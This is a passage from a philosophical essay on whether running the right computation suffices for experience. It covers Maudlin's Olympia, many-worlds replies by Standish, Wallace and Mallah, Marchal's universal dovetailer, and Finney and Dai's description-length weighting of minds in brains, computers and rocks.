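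Standish replies that the metal does make a difference if there are many worlds, because the troughs have different contents in other branches. Trough 2 is empty on the toy tape used earlier, but the table adds a branch in which it is full.

| | Trough 2 empty | Trough 2 full |
|---|---|---|
| **Klara** | fills it | drains it and carries on |
| **Olympia, copies free** | the arm fills it | a float starts a copy of Klara, which drains it and carries on |
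| **Olympia, copies jammed** | the arm fills it | a float releases the gears, which jam, and the program stops |

The two Olympias match in the left column but not in the right. If both columns describe real events, the machines differ in their physical activity, and Maudlin's supervenience thesis no longer implies that they have the same experience. Standish also covers programs with no inputs, which might correspond to dreams. Errors and noise would put such a program into the missing states in some branches. He concludes that a computational theory of mind conflicts with Maudlin's kind of supervenience only if there is a single, classical world.

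The reply would also deal with Pruss's example of a spirit who would have miraculously started a fire if a match had stayed unlit. The match does stay unlit in some branches, so the spirit would have to perform the miracle there, and a universe with the spirit would no longer physically duplicate one without it.

But the copies of Klara that move are all in other branches. Maudlin accepted supervenience because he thought an object with no physical effect on a brain can't start or stop a pain. Once branches have decohered, a gear turning in one has practically no effect on an arm in another, even less than the slack chain hanging next to that arm has.

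Suppose there is only one world, and someone builds a second Olympia in the next room and fills its trough 2. A copy of Klara starts up there, so the missing state now actually occurs. But the second machine's gears surely don't help to give the first machine a toothache. If the first machine has a toothache, that is partly because of what it would do if its own trough 2 were full, and it would have done the same before anyone built the second machine.

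Standish could answer that the two rooms contain different machines, while the branches contain the same one. Most Everettians would not describe the branches that way. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, argues that a system that gathers and uses information can't exist across branches, because decoherence would destroy any structure spread across them. On that account, there are two Olympias with a shared past, and each has its own experience, if any. Wallace allows that branches are not perfectly isolated. He compares them to planets, whose parts affect one another far more than they affect other planets, but an experience such as a toothache could hardly depend on such faint influences between branches.

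The wavefunction also contains more runs than Standish needs. If trough 2 is full in some branch, there are presumably also branches in which the metal has fallen out of the gears or the chains have rusted through. Only runs in which this machine, built as it is, receives a different tape are relevant to whether it runs the program. To pick them out, we have to answer the ordinary counterfactual question of what this machine would do with a different tape. Once we can answer that, it doesn't matter whether the runs in other branches take place.

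Another difficulty is that the other runs can have almost any weight (a branch's weight is its squared amplitude). The branch with a full trough 2 might have half the total weight if an operator set the trough by a quantum coin toss, but almost none if the operator followed a fixed plan. If those runs helped to make up the toothache, we would expect their weight to matter, but it is hard to believe that a machine's pain depends on how someone decided whether to fill a trough.

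Standish also offers a way out that doesn't rely on other branches. Perhaps a computation is conscious only if it receives inputs from an environment that is not itself computational. Dreams would pass this test, since a dreaming brain processes random noise from its own synapses. Olympia would fail it, but so would Klara, and so would a simulated brain that received a recording of someone's sensory signals. A functionalist who accepted this would have to say that two runs of the same program on the same inputs can differ in consciousness because of where the inputs came from. (Standish does not think the existence of many worlds rescues materialism in the end, for reasons that involve a program that runs every other program.)

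Mallah's *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) also assumes many worlds, but defends counterfactuals without using other branches. Mallah imagines a chaotic heap of electronic switches, wired so that each responds to certain others as if they were neighbouring squares on a grid. Someone who watched only the switches would see no grid. A second heap, flipping at random, might match the first for a while, but its switches would not be responding to any neighbours. Mallah concludes that a system's computation depends on the causal relations among its parts, not just on its activity. Maudlin could reply that signals in the wires are activity too, so the example doesn't show that idle parts matter. But the example does locate the relevant facts inside the machine, as functionalism requires.

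### What makes a branch a world

Everettians also need functionalism to argue that worlds are real. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how a wavefunction changes, and they contain no term for a cat or a world. In *Everett and Structure*, Wallace rejects the critics' view that worlds must either be written into the equations or be treated as an illusion. Physics has no term for tigers either. Wallace thinks that tigers are patterns in the behaviour of molecules, and that we should count a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict much more than theories that leave it out. He calls this *Dennett's criterion*, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nobody could predict a tiger's hunting by calculating the motion of every molecule in a national park, but a zoologist can do it quite well by studying tigers and deer.

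Wallace applies the criterion to quantum mechanics as follows:

1. A part of the wavefunction that is concentrated around one arrangement of matter moves almost exactly as classical physics says that arrangement would.
2. It therefore contains the same patterns as the classical system.
3. If being a cat is a matter of having a certain pattern, it contains a cat.
4. A wavefunction with two such parts, one for a living cat and one for a dead cat, contains two patterns. Decoherence keeps them from disturbing each other.
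5. There are therefore two cats, each in its own world.

*Many Worlds?* (2014) compares the two cats to waves in Portsmouth harbour. If one wave is moving north and another west, nobody worries about how the same water can move in two directions, because there are two waves.

A sceptic might say that the wavefunction only simulates a classical world. Wallace replies that this assumes its conclusion, because we observe only the world's structure, which would be the same either way. The dispute resembles the one about simulated water, but Wallace's argument requires functionalism about things like cats and ions. This differs from computational functionalism, and it leaves open whether a computer running a brain's program feels pain. A branch contains whole brains, with their ions and membranes, so someone can accept that an ion is whatever pattern in the wavefunction behaves like an ion and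 still think that only things with ions feel pain.

Everettians who use functionalism about minds can't solve the implementation problem by appealing to branches, because they need to solve it before they can say what a branch contains. Wallace admits that almost any arrangement of atoms counts as some sort of pattern. Decoherence doesn't narrow the choice of patterns enough, because there are many ways to divide the universe into a system and its surroundings, and many of them seem to give histories that look nothing like the classical world.

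*Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* (2024) describes a similar difficulty. We can rewrite a quantum state in new variables, and some changes of variables leave the laws of motion unchanged. If structure alone makes something an observer, then systems that are not observers may look like observers in the new variables. This resembles Putnam's problem with the rock, except that we choose variables instead of a mapping.

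Dennett's criterion does seem to exclude the rock, because Putnam's mapping can't be used to predict anything. But the criterion has two weaknesses as a rule for minds. First, it gives no way to choose between equally useful descriptions, as both readings of Shagrir's gates might be. Second, a useful pattern need not have a mind. Wallace describes a chess computer whose moves we predict best by assuming that it has plans and beliefs, but he leaves open whether it really has them or only "pseudo-believes". A theory of chess doesn't need to settle this, but a functionalist has to know whether something is in pain.

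The criterion may also cover only part of what objects are like. *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) criticizes Wallace for moving from how classical objects behave to their structure, and asks whether all the properties of tables and chairs are merely structural. The same question about felt experience divides functionalists from their opponents.

Everettians can avoid relying on functionalism by adding a law of nature that says which quantum states come with which experiences. These proposals are called *many-minds* theories. Wallace thinks accepting one means giving up any hope of explaining consciousness by what brains do.

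### Counting computations in a wavefunction

Mallah tries to solve the implementation problem for wavefunctions with exact rules, whereas Wallace relies on usefulness. Mallah's Many Computations Interpretation defines what it means for a wavefunction to implement a computation, gives a way to count implementations, and treats probability as a ratio of those counts.

To find a computation in a wavefunction, we start from a fixed description, in which the wavefunction assigns an amplitude to every possible arrangement of particles. Mallah does not allow us to switch to other variables, since that would let in false implementations. We then pick out a branch by the state of its surroundings, B, and define the computation's substates from the part of the wavefunction that goes with B. For two particles joined by a spring, Mallah suggests

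X₁ = C ∫∫ |Ψ(x₁, x₂, B)|² x₁ dx₁ dx₂

and a matching formula for X₂. Here Ψ is the wavefunction, x₁ and x₂ are the possible positions of the particles, and C is a constant that makes the squared amplitudes in the branch add up to 1. X₁ is then the average position of the first particle in that branch. The two averages accelerate towards or away from each other just as classical particles on a spring would, so they implement the classical system.

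Both averages depend on all of Ψ in the branch, which Mallah's independence rules would normally forbid. But swapping values of x₂ does not change X₁, so his exception for the rows and columns of a grid also applies.

The mapping does not involve other branches. We check its counterfactuals by asking how the wavefunction would have changed if the part belonging to B had been different. So Mallah can accept many worlds without making the experience in one world depend on events in another.

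Mallah then defines the *measure* of an experience as the number of independent implementations that give rise to it. He takes the probability of seeing an outcome of a quantum experiment to be the measure of the experience of seeing it, divided by the total measure for all outcomes. It can't be the chance that only that outcome happens, because all of them do. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (Mallah, 2008) gives an example in which two computer brains run one computation and a third runs another. The probability of being one of the matching pair is 2/3.

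Measure and probability can change separately. Suppose three observers in three branches have equal measure, so that each has a probability of 1/3. If one dies, the others each have a probability of 1/2, although their measures are unchanged.

Mallah includes the word "independent" because of what he calls the Problem of Size. Imagine a computer whose switches can each be set to any whole number from −10 to 10. In practice every switch is at +4 or −4, which the computer treats as 1 and 0. One mapping might apply only to switches at sizes 1, 4 and 7, and another only to those at sizes 4 and 9. There are 2⁹ = 512 sets of sizes from 1 to 10 that include 4, and each gives a valid mapping. If all of them counted, the computer would have the measure of 512 people.

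The 512 mappings are not independent because they all depend on the same switches, so we couldn't start one in a different state from the others. Mallah considers several rules for independence. One rule counts two implementations separately only if we could have started each in any state, whatever state the other started in. A stricter rule requires them to meet the same conditions as the separate substates of a single computation. Under either rule, the 512 mappings count as one implementation.

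### Two thirds or one half

Whether this way of counting agrees with experiment depends on what it implies about amplitudes. Mallah uses a state with three terms:

[A(1 + 2) + B3] / √3

A and B are two possible observations, and 1, 2 and 3 are different states of the surroundings. Multiplying out the brackets gives the terms A1, A2 and B3, each with an amplitude of 1/√3 and therefore a squared amplitude of 1/3.

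| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Born rule: add the squared amplitudes | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal weight for each kind of observation | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Experiments agree with the Born rule, not the equal-weight rule. If physicists prepared this state 900 times, they would expect A about 600 times under the Born rule and about 450 times under the equal-weight rule.

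Counting terms would also give A two thirds, but only because of how we happened to write the wavefunction. If we treat the surroundings 1 + 2 as a single state, D, the same wavefunction has two terms, AD and B3, and counting them gives A and B 1/2 each. Wallace similarly points out that there is no fact about how many branches have sunny weather tomorrow, because decoherence is gradual and has no natural smallest step, although the combined weight of those branches is well defined.

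Mallah agrees that branches can't be counted, but thinks implementations can. But the count seems to ignore amplitude. Halving a wave's amplitude everywhere doesn't change how its parts affect one another, so the wave should implement the same computations as many times as before. The count would then not follow the Born rule, and the Many Computations Interpretation would conflict with experiment. Mallah accepts that this could happen. If counting implementations correctly gave the wrong probabilities, we would have to reject either computational functionalism or standard many-worlds physics.

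The count must also not double a person's measure every time the universe branches. If it did, nearly all of that measure would lie in the last moments of life. Mallah, writing in 2007, points out that he should then have expected to find himself in a much later year.

### A derivation from noise

Mallah's main proposal for recovering the Born rule is that faint random waves fill the whole wavefunction. A computation works only if it can overcome this noise, which is harder for a computation carried by a weaker wave.

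Let A now stand for a wave's amplitude and *n* for the strength of the noise. A mapping can add up the wave over some volume *V* of possible arrangements of particles. The signal grows in proportion to *V*. The noise grows only as √*V*, because random ups and downs partly cancel. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to

A*V* / (*n*√*V*) = A√*V* / *n*

If a reliable computation needs this ratio to reach a fixed level, √*V* must be proportional to *n*/A, and *V* to *n*²/A². The number of implementations that fit into the available space is inversely proportional to the volume each one needs, so it is proportional to A²/*n*². With twice the amplitude, each implementation needs a quarter of the volume, and four times as many fit. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, measure is proportional to squared amplitude, and the three-term state gives 2/3 and 1/3.

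This is a neat result, because it finds a squared amplitude in the ordinary statistics of noise without assuming the Born rule. But it needs noise that is random, evenly spread and present everywhere, and Weissman (2014), in *Is the Born Rule Anthropically Determined?*, objects that there is no independent reason to believe in it. Mallah considers where it might come from:

- **Other branches.** Every branch spreads faintly into the others, but not evenly. Suppose someone launches a rocket only if a particle's spin turns out to be "up". The branch with the rocket is unusual, so it has few similar branches near it and less noise. More implementations fit into it, which makes "up" more probable than the Born rule allows. Mallah calls this the Rocket Problem and tentatively concludes that noise from other branches won't do.
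- **Radiation from the expansion of the universe.** It would be evenly spread, but so faint that the noise from other branches would probably swamp it.
- **The beginning of the universe.** The original wavefunction might have included a faint, even background. This would avoid the Rocket Problem, but Mallah admits that it appeals to unknown physics.

Noise could also produce observers. In a large enough space of possibilities, random waves would sometimes form a working brain. If such brains outnumbered ordinary ones, most observers would have experiences quite unlike ours.

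Weissman tries to supply the missing reason. He argues that a mind can plan only if probabilities are consistent, so that, for example, the chance that a cat survives on Tuesday doesn't depend on what happens to it on Wednesday. Only the Born rule gives such probabilities, and only a universe with the right noise would follow it. If universes with every possible starting state exist, anyone able to think about this must live in one with that noise. This explains the noise only by assuming a vast collection of universes, and Weissman can't name a new prediction that would test it, though he notes that the Born rule might be slightly inexact.

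Mallah's second route to the Born rule is to assume that, in an infinite count, each implementation corresponds to a piece of the wavefunction with the same squared amplitude. The rule follows immediately from this assumption. He concedes that critics could say he chose it for that reason, and that it shows at most that his interpretation is compatible with the rule.

The whole programme is open to the same complaint, since its rules for implementation and independence don't follow from any simple principle and can look adjusted to give acceptable answers. It also seems unable to predict anything until someone settles several hard problems in turn: what implementation is, which computations are conscious, and how a wavefunction implements these very complicated computations. It would be surprising if the results of simple physics experiments depended on the details of what makes a computation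 conscious. Many-minds theories can require much less, such as that an observer have memories and a consistent history.

Mallah's argument from noise partly answers the worry about details. In this argument, the ratio between two outcomes is the same whichever computation the observer runs, so nobody needs to know which computations are conscious. But the argument still depends on the noise and on an accepted rule for what counts as an implementation, and Mallah wrote in 2008 that it was unclear how to count implementations properly.

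### How much of an experience there is

Suppose functionalists are right that a brain and a computer running the same computation have the same toothache. If measure depends on how a thing is built, there could still be more of that toothache in one than in the other. This would be like having extra copies of the same letter. The pain would not be stronger or longer, since either change would make it a different experience.

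Computational functionalism allows implementations of the same computation to differ in measure, because it concerns which computations are sufficient for which mental states, not how much each implementation counts. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't exclude such a difference either. In that argument, the case of Joe, whose neurons are being replaced by chips, is supposed to be absurd because he has faint experiences but believes they are vivid. If the replacement reduced only his measure, his experiences would stay vivid and his beliefs about them would stay true.

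Mallah expects one implementation per machine for ordinary computers described by classical physics, whatever their hardware, so a brain and a computer would count equally. Quantum mechanics makes this less certain, because the count depends on the volume in which a computation can work. For example, if one of two computers of the same make leaves one bit of memory unused, that computer works whichever way the bit is set, so it seems to work in twice the volume and to have twice the measure.

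Mallah argues that the advantage disappears. If the spare bit almost never flips, the flipped states have so little amplitude that noise overwhelms them, and they add almost nothing. If it flips often, the unflipped states lose the amplitude that the flipped ones gain.

Mallah needs an argument like this because brains change when people learn things. If an interesting result made a brain grow more connections than a boring result did, and more connections meant more measure, people would see interesting results more often than the Born rule predicts. But the spare bit is an easy case because the computers are otherwise identical, and Mallah does not compare neurons with chips in this argument.

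Wallace tries to rule out such effects by arguing that rational people who know they are about to branch must weight their futures by squared amplitude alone. The philosopher David Albert answered with a deliberately silly rule that multiplies each branch's squared amplitude by the observer's mass in kilograms, on the grounds that there is more of a fat person. As Mallah reports, Wallace calls this rule irrational because people would want to force diets on their future selves, who would resist. Mallah replies that if heavier people really had more consciousness, their future selves would have the same reason to stay heavy, so there would be no conflict. Nobody believes Albert's rule, but it shows that rationality alone doesn't rule out a measure that depends on the body, such as one that favours neurons over chips.

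Evidence for such differences in measure would be hard to find. Mallah notes that if female brains produced more measure than male ones, the probability of being female would be higher than the female share of the population. But each person can observe only their own case, and a single observation is very weak evidence. A mind that checked whether it was made of neurons or chips would also have only one observation.

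If measure did differ, the difference might matter morally. Mallah thinks that reducing the measure of a life is like reducing the number of people, and he hopes that small details of construction don't have a large effect. That hope seems out of place. If a computer's toothache had a thousandth of the measure of a brain's, then on Mallah's view it would be just to give it a thousandth of the weight. In practice, few people would base their treatment of someone who says she is in pain on a calculation that nobody can test.

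## Replies that suppose every computation exists

A functionalist who can't find an acceptable rule for implementation can instead accept that computations are everywhere and deny that this refutes the theory. The programmer Hal Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, lists three statements that all seem true but can't all be true together:

- Whether a system runs a given program is a matter of interpretation.
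- Running the right program is enough to create any conscious being.
- Whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter.

Searle denies that running a program is enough to have a mind. Chalmers and Mallah argue that which programs a system runs doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Someone could also deny that particular minds exist objectively, and say that a sofa contains Einstein's mind from some points of view. Or they could suppose that every computation exists, regardless of what physical objects do.

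### One program that runs all the others

In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) takes a version of functionalism as a working hypothesis, without arguing that it is true, and asks what follows. His version assumes that doctors could replace a person's brain with a digital copy, made at some level of detail, without the person noticing any change. It also assumes that all universal computers can imitate one another exactly, and that statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of people and of any physical universe. He calls this last assumption *arithmetical realism*, and it does not imply that only numbers exist.

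The *universal dovetailer* is a program that runs every program on every input. It can't finish one program before it starts the next, because some programs never stop. It also can't skip those programs, because no method can identify in advance exactly which programs always give an answer. If one could, we could list those programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs Pₙ on *n* and adds 1. The new program would also always give an answer, so it would be on the list, say as Pₖ. Given *k*, its output would then have to equal both Pₖ(*k*) and Pₖ(*k*) + 1, which is impossible.

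The dovetailer avoids the problem by running programs a step at a time. One possible order is:

| Round | What the dovetailer runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 of program 1 |
| 2 | step 2 of program 1, step 1 of program 2 |
| 3 | step 3 of program 1, step 2 of program 2, step 1 of program 3 |

After 1,000 rounds, the dovetailer has run 500,500 steps, including 1,000 steps of program 1 and a single step of program 1,000. It eventually runs every step of every program. If functionalism is true, a dovetailer that ran long enough would therefore produce every possible experience.

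### Why nobody can tell which run is theirs

Marchal prepares for this idea with stories about teleportation. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller and destroys her body, and another machine rebuilds her in Helsinki from the data. She survives if his hypothesis is true. If the data sit in storage for a year before the rebuilding, her diary will contain no record of that year.

Now suppose that machines rebuild the traveller in both Washington and Moscow. An observer can predict with certainty that one person will arrive in each city. But neither person will write "I am in both cities" in her diary, so before she leaves, the traveller can't predict which city she will find herself in. Marchal gives each city a probability of 1/2. A delay in rebuilding her in Moscow can't change these probabilities, because she couldn't detect it. Replacing the cities with perfect simulations can't change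 them either.

A dovetailer would reach her present state infinitely often, in different programs and after different delays. These programs all produce the same experiences up to now but differ in what they produce next. Standish infers that she can't tell which program she is, and that even an all-knowing god couldn't know what she will experience next, since she has many futures and no single one is the real one. If she drops a pen, what she should expect to see depends on all the runs that pass through her state. The laws of physics would then be regularities in those runs.

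The same dovetailer could run on gears, or on pebbles that a child moves around a grid forever, and the experiences in it would be the same. Standish concludes that supposing our minds run on a particular piece of hardware explains nothing.

This conclusion requires a universe that can run enough of the dovetailer. In a smaller universe, the hardware would matter because it would determine which programs ran. To remove this requirement, Marchal appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more things than we need. If arithmetic can explain why minds believe in a physical world, a real one is redundant. He also uses the movie graph argument, which he thinks shows that experience cannot depend on physical activity.

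Neither is convincing. It is true that the odd–even automaton outputs "Odd" after three 1s even if nobody builds the relay box, but it does not follow that anything has gone through the automaton's states, let alone that a more complicated set of arithmetical truths feels pain. And functionalists who answered Maudlin by accepting that idle parts matter can give the same answer to the movie graph argument.

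### Weighing the programs

If every experience occurs, we need a reason to expect some rather than others. Standish proposes a measure:

μ(αᵢₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) *u*ₚ(αᵢₖ), added up over every program *p* in *P*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *P* is the set of all programs for some fixed universal machine *U*, and *p* is one of them.
- ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) is the chance of writing *p* by tossing a coin for each bit.
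- αᵢₖ is a group of programs that perform the same computation for their first *k* steps, including what they would have done in other circumstances. The index *i* says which group.
- *u*ₚ(αᵢₖ) is 1 if *p* eventually runs some program in the group, and 0 if it never does.
- μ(αᵢₖ) is the resulting weight of the group.

If only three programs ever run a member of some group, and they are 3, 5 and 5 bits long, the group's weight is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. For conscious programs, a group corresponds to a moment of experience. The weights of all moments add up to infinity, so they can't be used directly as probabilities, but Standish compares a moment with each of its possible successors by dividing one weight by the other.

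Under this formula, a dovetailer adds the same weight to every group, because it runs every program. If the shortest dovetailer were 1,000 bits long, every group would have a weight of at least 2^(−1000), even one whose shortest direct program was a million bits long. The measure would then hardly distinguish a mind in an orderly world from a mind surrounded by noise if both took much more than 1,000 bits to specify.

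Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, describes a related difficulty. The traveller from Brussels will now wake up in ten simulations, one of Washington and nine identical ones of Moscow. The probability of Moscow is 9/10 if each simulation counts separately, but 1/2 if indistinguishable experiences count only once. Marchal's earlier steps rely on what the traveller can't tell apart, which favours 1/2. But by the same rule, each distinguishable next moment should get equal weight. A brain with 20 on–off inputs has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible next inputs. Most of them are noise, so she should expect to see that whatever she does.

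Marchal responds by weighing whole histories instead of single moments. He admits he has never been able to define the right probabilities intuitively, and he turned to formal logic to look for them.

### Dust, clocks and mathematical structures

Other writers reach similar conclusions from different assumptions about what exists. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man who lives as a computer simulation counts to ten while the computer calculates his states out of order and in scattered places, and he notices nothing. His conclusion, called the *dust theory*, is that no computer has to put his states in order, because the scattered events of the universe, the "dust", already contain them, and nothing outside the pattern of his mind has to pick it out.

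In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) notes that we need a translation to see what a simulation is simulating. A translation that is too hard for us today might be easy tomorrow, so he sees no principled limit on which translations to accept. He accepts every mathematically possible one, including an enormous table that lists what each state stands for. A clock then simulates a whole world for anyone with a book that gives the meaning of each tick. But the reader could follow that world from the book alone, so the clock is unnecessary. Moravec concludes that minds exist as abstract mathematical objects, and that brains, robots and books are only ways of looking at them.

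The physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis is more general. It holds that every mathematical structure is physically real and that our universe is one of them.

| View | What has to exist | What a brain does |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal | truths of arithmetic that hold independently of us | appears in the experiences of minds that arithmetic contains |
| Dust theory | enough events, in any order and at any distance | supplies one set of events among many |
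| Moravec | every possible interpretation, as an abstract object | gives other people access to a mind |
| Tegmark | every mathematical structure | forms part of one structure |

On all four views, Putnam's rock need not trouble a functionalist. If a toothache exists in any case, it is no more absurd that someone can also find it in a rock. But Moravec also accepts that people who run a simulation full of suffering are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, since the suffering already exists and they only look on. He still thinks that cruelty to people matters more than cruelty in a game, but only because it has worse consequences for our own future. A functionalist who accepts this no longer has the ordinary reason for caring whether a thing is in pain.

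### The cost of finding a mind

Moravec compares the set of all interpretations to a library that holds every possible book in alphabetical order. The library contains every great story but no information. To find a book, a reader has to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on, which takes as much work as writing it. Finney and the computer scientist Wei Dai developed a similar idea into a rule for weighing experiences.

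In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) imagined a computer that runs a conscious program while a second computer copies the first one's state after every operation. There is one instance of consciousness if consciousness depends on computation, but two if it depends on information. Dai leaned towards information because nobody had defined when a thing runs a computation. In *The implementation problem*, Mallah (1999) replied that nobody had defined when a thing contains the right information either.

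Dai's answer, as Finney explained it later that month, was to add up the information needed to create a mind and the information needed to locate it. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is very short, and one of its numbers will be a complete record of someone's afternoon. But if the record is a billion bits long, specifying which number it is takes about a billion bits, so the counting program contributes almost nothing to that afternoon. Similarly, some molecular collisions in a vat of water may match the firing of a person's neurons, but picking them out would require something like a full simulation of the brain.

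In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney gives the proposal a general form. The *universal distribution* gives each pattern of information the probability that a universal machine would output it when running a random program. If the shortest program that outputs the pattern is *K* bits long, this is roughly 2^(−*K*). The *absolute self-selection assumption* tells you to treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with heavier ones more likely. Finney assumes that only patterns of information exist. He expects most of a human experience's weight to come from programs in two parts, one that produces a universe and one that finds the experience in it. If the parts take *n* and *m* bits, the weight is

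2^(−(*n* + *m*))

### An invented example

Suppose a brain, a computer and a rock are in the same universe, and we want to extract the same toothache from each. The program for the universe is the same in each case, so we can ignore *n* and compare only the mappings. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Length of the mapping | Weight | How many times heavier the brain's toothache is |
|---|---|---|---|
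| **Brain** | 100 bits | 2^(−100) | 1 |
| **Computer** | 120 bits | 2^(−120) | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| **Rock** | 1,000,000 bits | 2^(−1,000,000) | 2^999,900, a number with 301,000 digits |

The rock still has a toothache, but the toothache has so little weight that those of all the rocks in the visible universe together would make no difference. Arguably the toothache doesn't even belong to the rock, because if a million bits are enough to write it out in full, the program could produce the same output without using the rock.

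This rule depends only on states that actually occur, so it needs no counterfactuals. The metal between Olympia's gears makes no difference, and neither does deleting the unused branches of Bishop's robot. This is an advantage, because the rule can discount rocks without requiring an explanation of how idle parts could affect a toothache. But it also gives a recording of the computer about as much weight as the computer itself, and many functionalists would find a conscious recording nearly as hard to accept as a conscious rock.

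### Opposite answers about brains and computers

On Marchal's view, the substrate is irrelevant. Standish's formula includes programs and their lengths, but no neurons or chips. If a brain and a computer run the same program for a toothache, arithmetic already contains that toothache infinitely many times, and building a second computer adds nothing to it.

On the description-length view, the mapping has to extract the experience from a physical object, so how the object is built affects the weight. Finney acknowledged in June 1999 that this contradicts a standard premise of computationalism, that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of or how it works. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) predicts that if anyone learns to miniaturize or speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves as such a mind, unless there are very many of them.

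Small, brief things get less weight because they take more bits to locate. If a mind is half as wide in each of three dimensions, there are eight times as many places where it could be, so specifying its position takes three more bits. If it also runs twice as fast, specifying when it runs takes one more. These four extra bits reduce its weight to a sixteenth. A chip might need fewer bits overall if its states were easier to read than a brain's, and extra copies would add weight, so the theory does not always favour brains.

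As with counting implementations in a wavefunction, a difference in weight alone is compatible with computational functionalism. But hardware would then matter to ethics and to what we should expect, even if functionalism is true.

### Which machine sets the lengths

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Finney points out that for any pattern, someone can design a universal machine that outputs it from a very short program. We could therefore choose a machine specifically so that a short program maps his couch to Einstein's mind.

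The usual reply is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. A program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so the lengths of a pattern's shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. This reply works much better for rocks than for computers. In the invented example, a second machine might lengthen the brain's mapping by 11 bits to 111 and shorten the computer's by 11 to 109, which would give the computer's toothache more weight than the brain's. A machine would have to change each length by about half a million bits to do the same for the rock. The theory can therefore exclude the rock unless someone chooses a very contrived machine. But realistic translators are much longer than 11 bits, so the theory can't determine whether a brain's experience outweighs a computer's.

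Finney hopes that one machine will someday turn out to be the natural standard, but admits that computability theory offers no obvious candidate. Standish thinks his own measure is the same for every reference machine, because he can express each group's weight in terms of the other groups' weights. But his equation only multiplies and divides each term by the same quantity, so it holds for each machine separately and doesn't show that any two machines give the same measure.

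Preferring short programs is a choice. It makes lawless worlds unlikely, because a world full of random events takes a longer program to specify. Paddy Leahy, whom Finney quotes in a 2005 message, found this preference suspicious because we can get any answer we like by picking the right measure. Leahy suspected that people in a very complicated universe would write papers defending "natural" measures that give complexity more weight.

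The proposal also fits badly with many-worlds physics. A universe that keeps branching is so large that locating one observer in it takes an enormous number of bits, which means it would contribute almost nothing to our experiences. Finney considers rejecting many worlds for this reason and supposing that quantum events only look random because a short program generates them. A functionalist who wants to use both this reply and Standish's reply about other branches has to solve this problem.

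Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, calls the theory flawed but useful as a stepping stone. One worry was that an AI built on it could never believe in an uncomputable process, whatever evidence it saw. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai later gave up the theory for updateless decision theory, a theory about how to make decisions.

### What is left for the brain to explain

If experience depends on the brain, the fact that an anaesthetic acts on neurons at least begins to explain why the patient stops feeling pain. Marchal has to say that brains and anaesthetics are regularities in the experiences that arithmetic contains, and that a proper measure would make painless continuations more likely after an injection. He accepts that physics must follow from his theory, and that his hypothesis is false if that physics doesn't match what we observe. But until someone finds the measure,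 the theory doesn't explain why the injection works, or even why there are stable objects.

The description-length view keeps more of the ordinary explanation, because the program for a universe produces brains, and the injection changes what the second program can find in them. The brain is still only one of many places from which a program could read the experience, though for creatures like us, reading it from the brain may take by far the shortest program.

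The problem of false implementations also arises for abstract objects. Mallah points out that one computation can implement another if we treat the first one's states as physical states and its rules as physical laws. If any mapping is allowed, the abstract program that counts 1, 2, 3 then implements every mind, just as the rock did. False computations would exist in Tegmark's mathematical structures too, and Mallah suggests that his own criteria for implementation could apply there.

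Someone who supposes that every computation exists still needs a rule about mappings, even though they might not care about a few false minds. The counting program is very short, so if it qualified as running every mind, it would give them all the same large weight, and orderly experiences would be no more likely than chaotic ones. Description length is one such rule, although it gives degrees instead of a yes or no, and someone could adopt it without believing in other universes. Finney used it that way to explain why Einstein's brain had Einstein's mind and his sofa doesn't.
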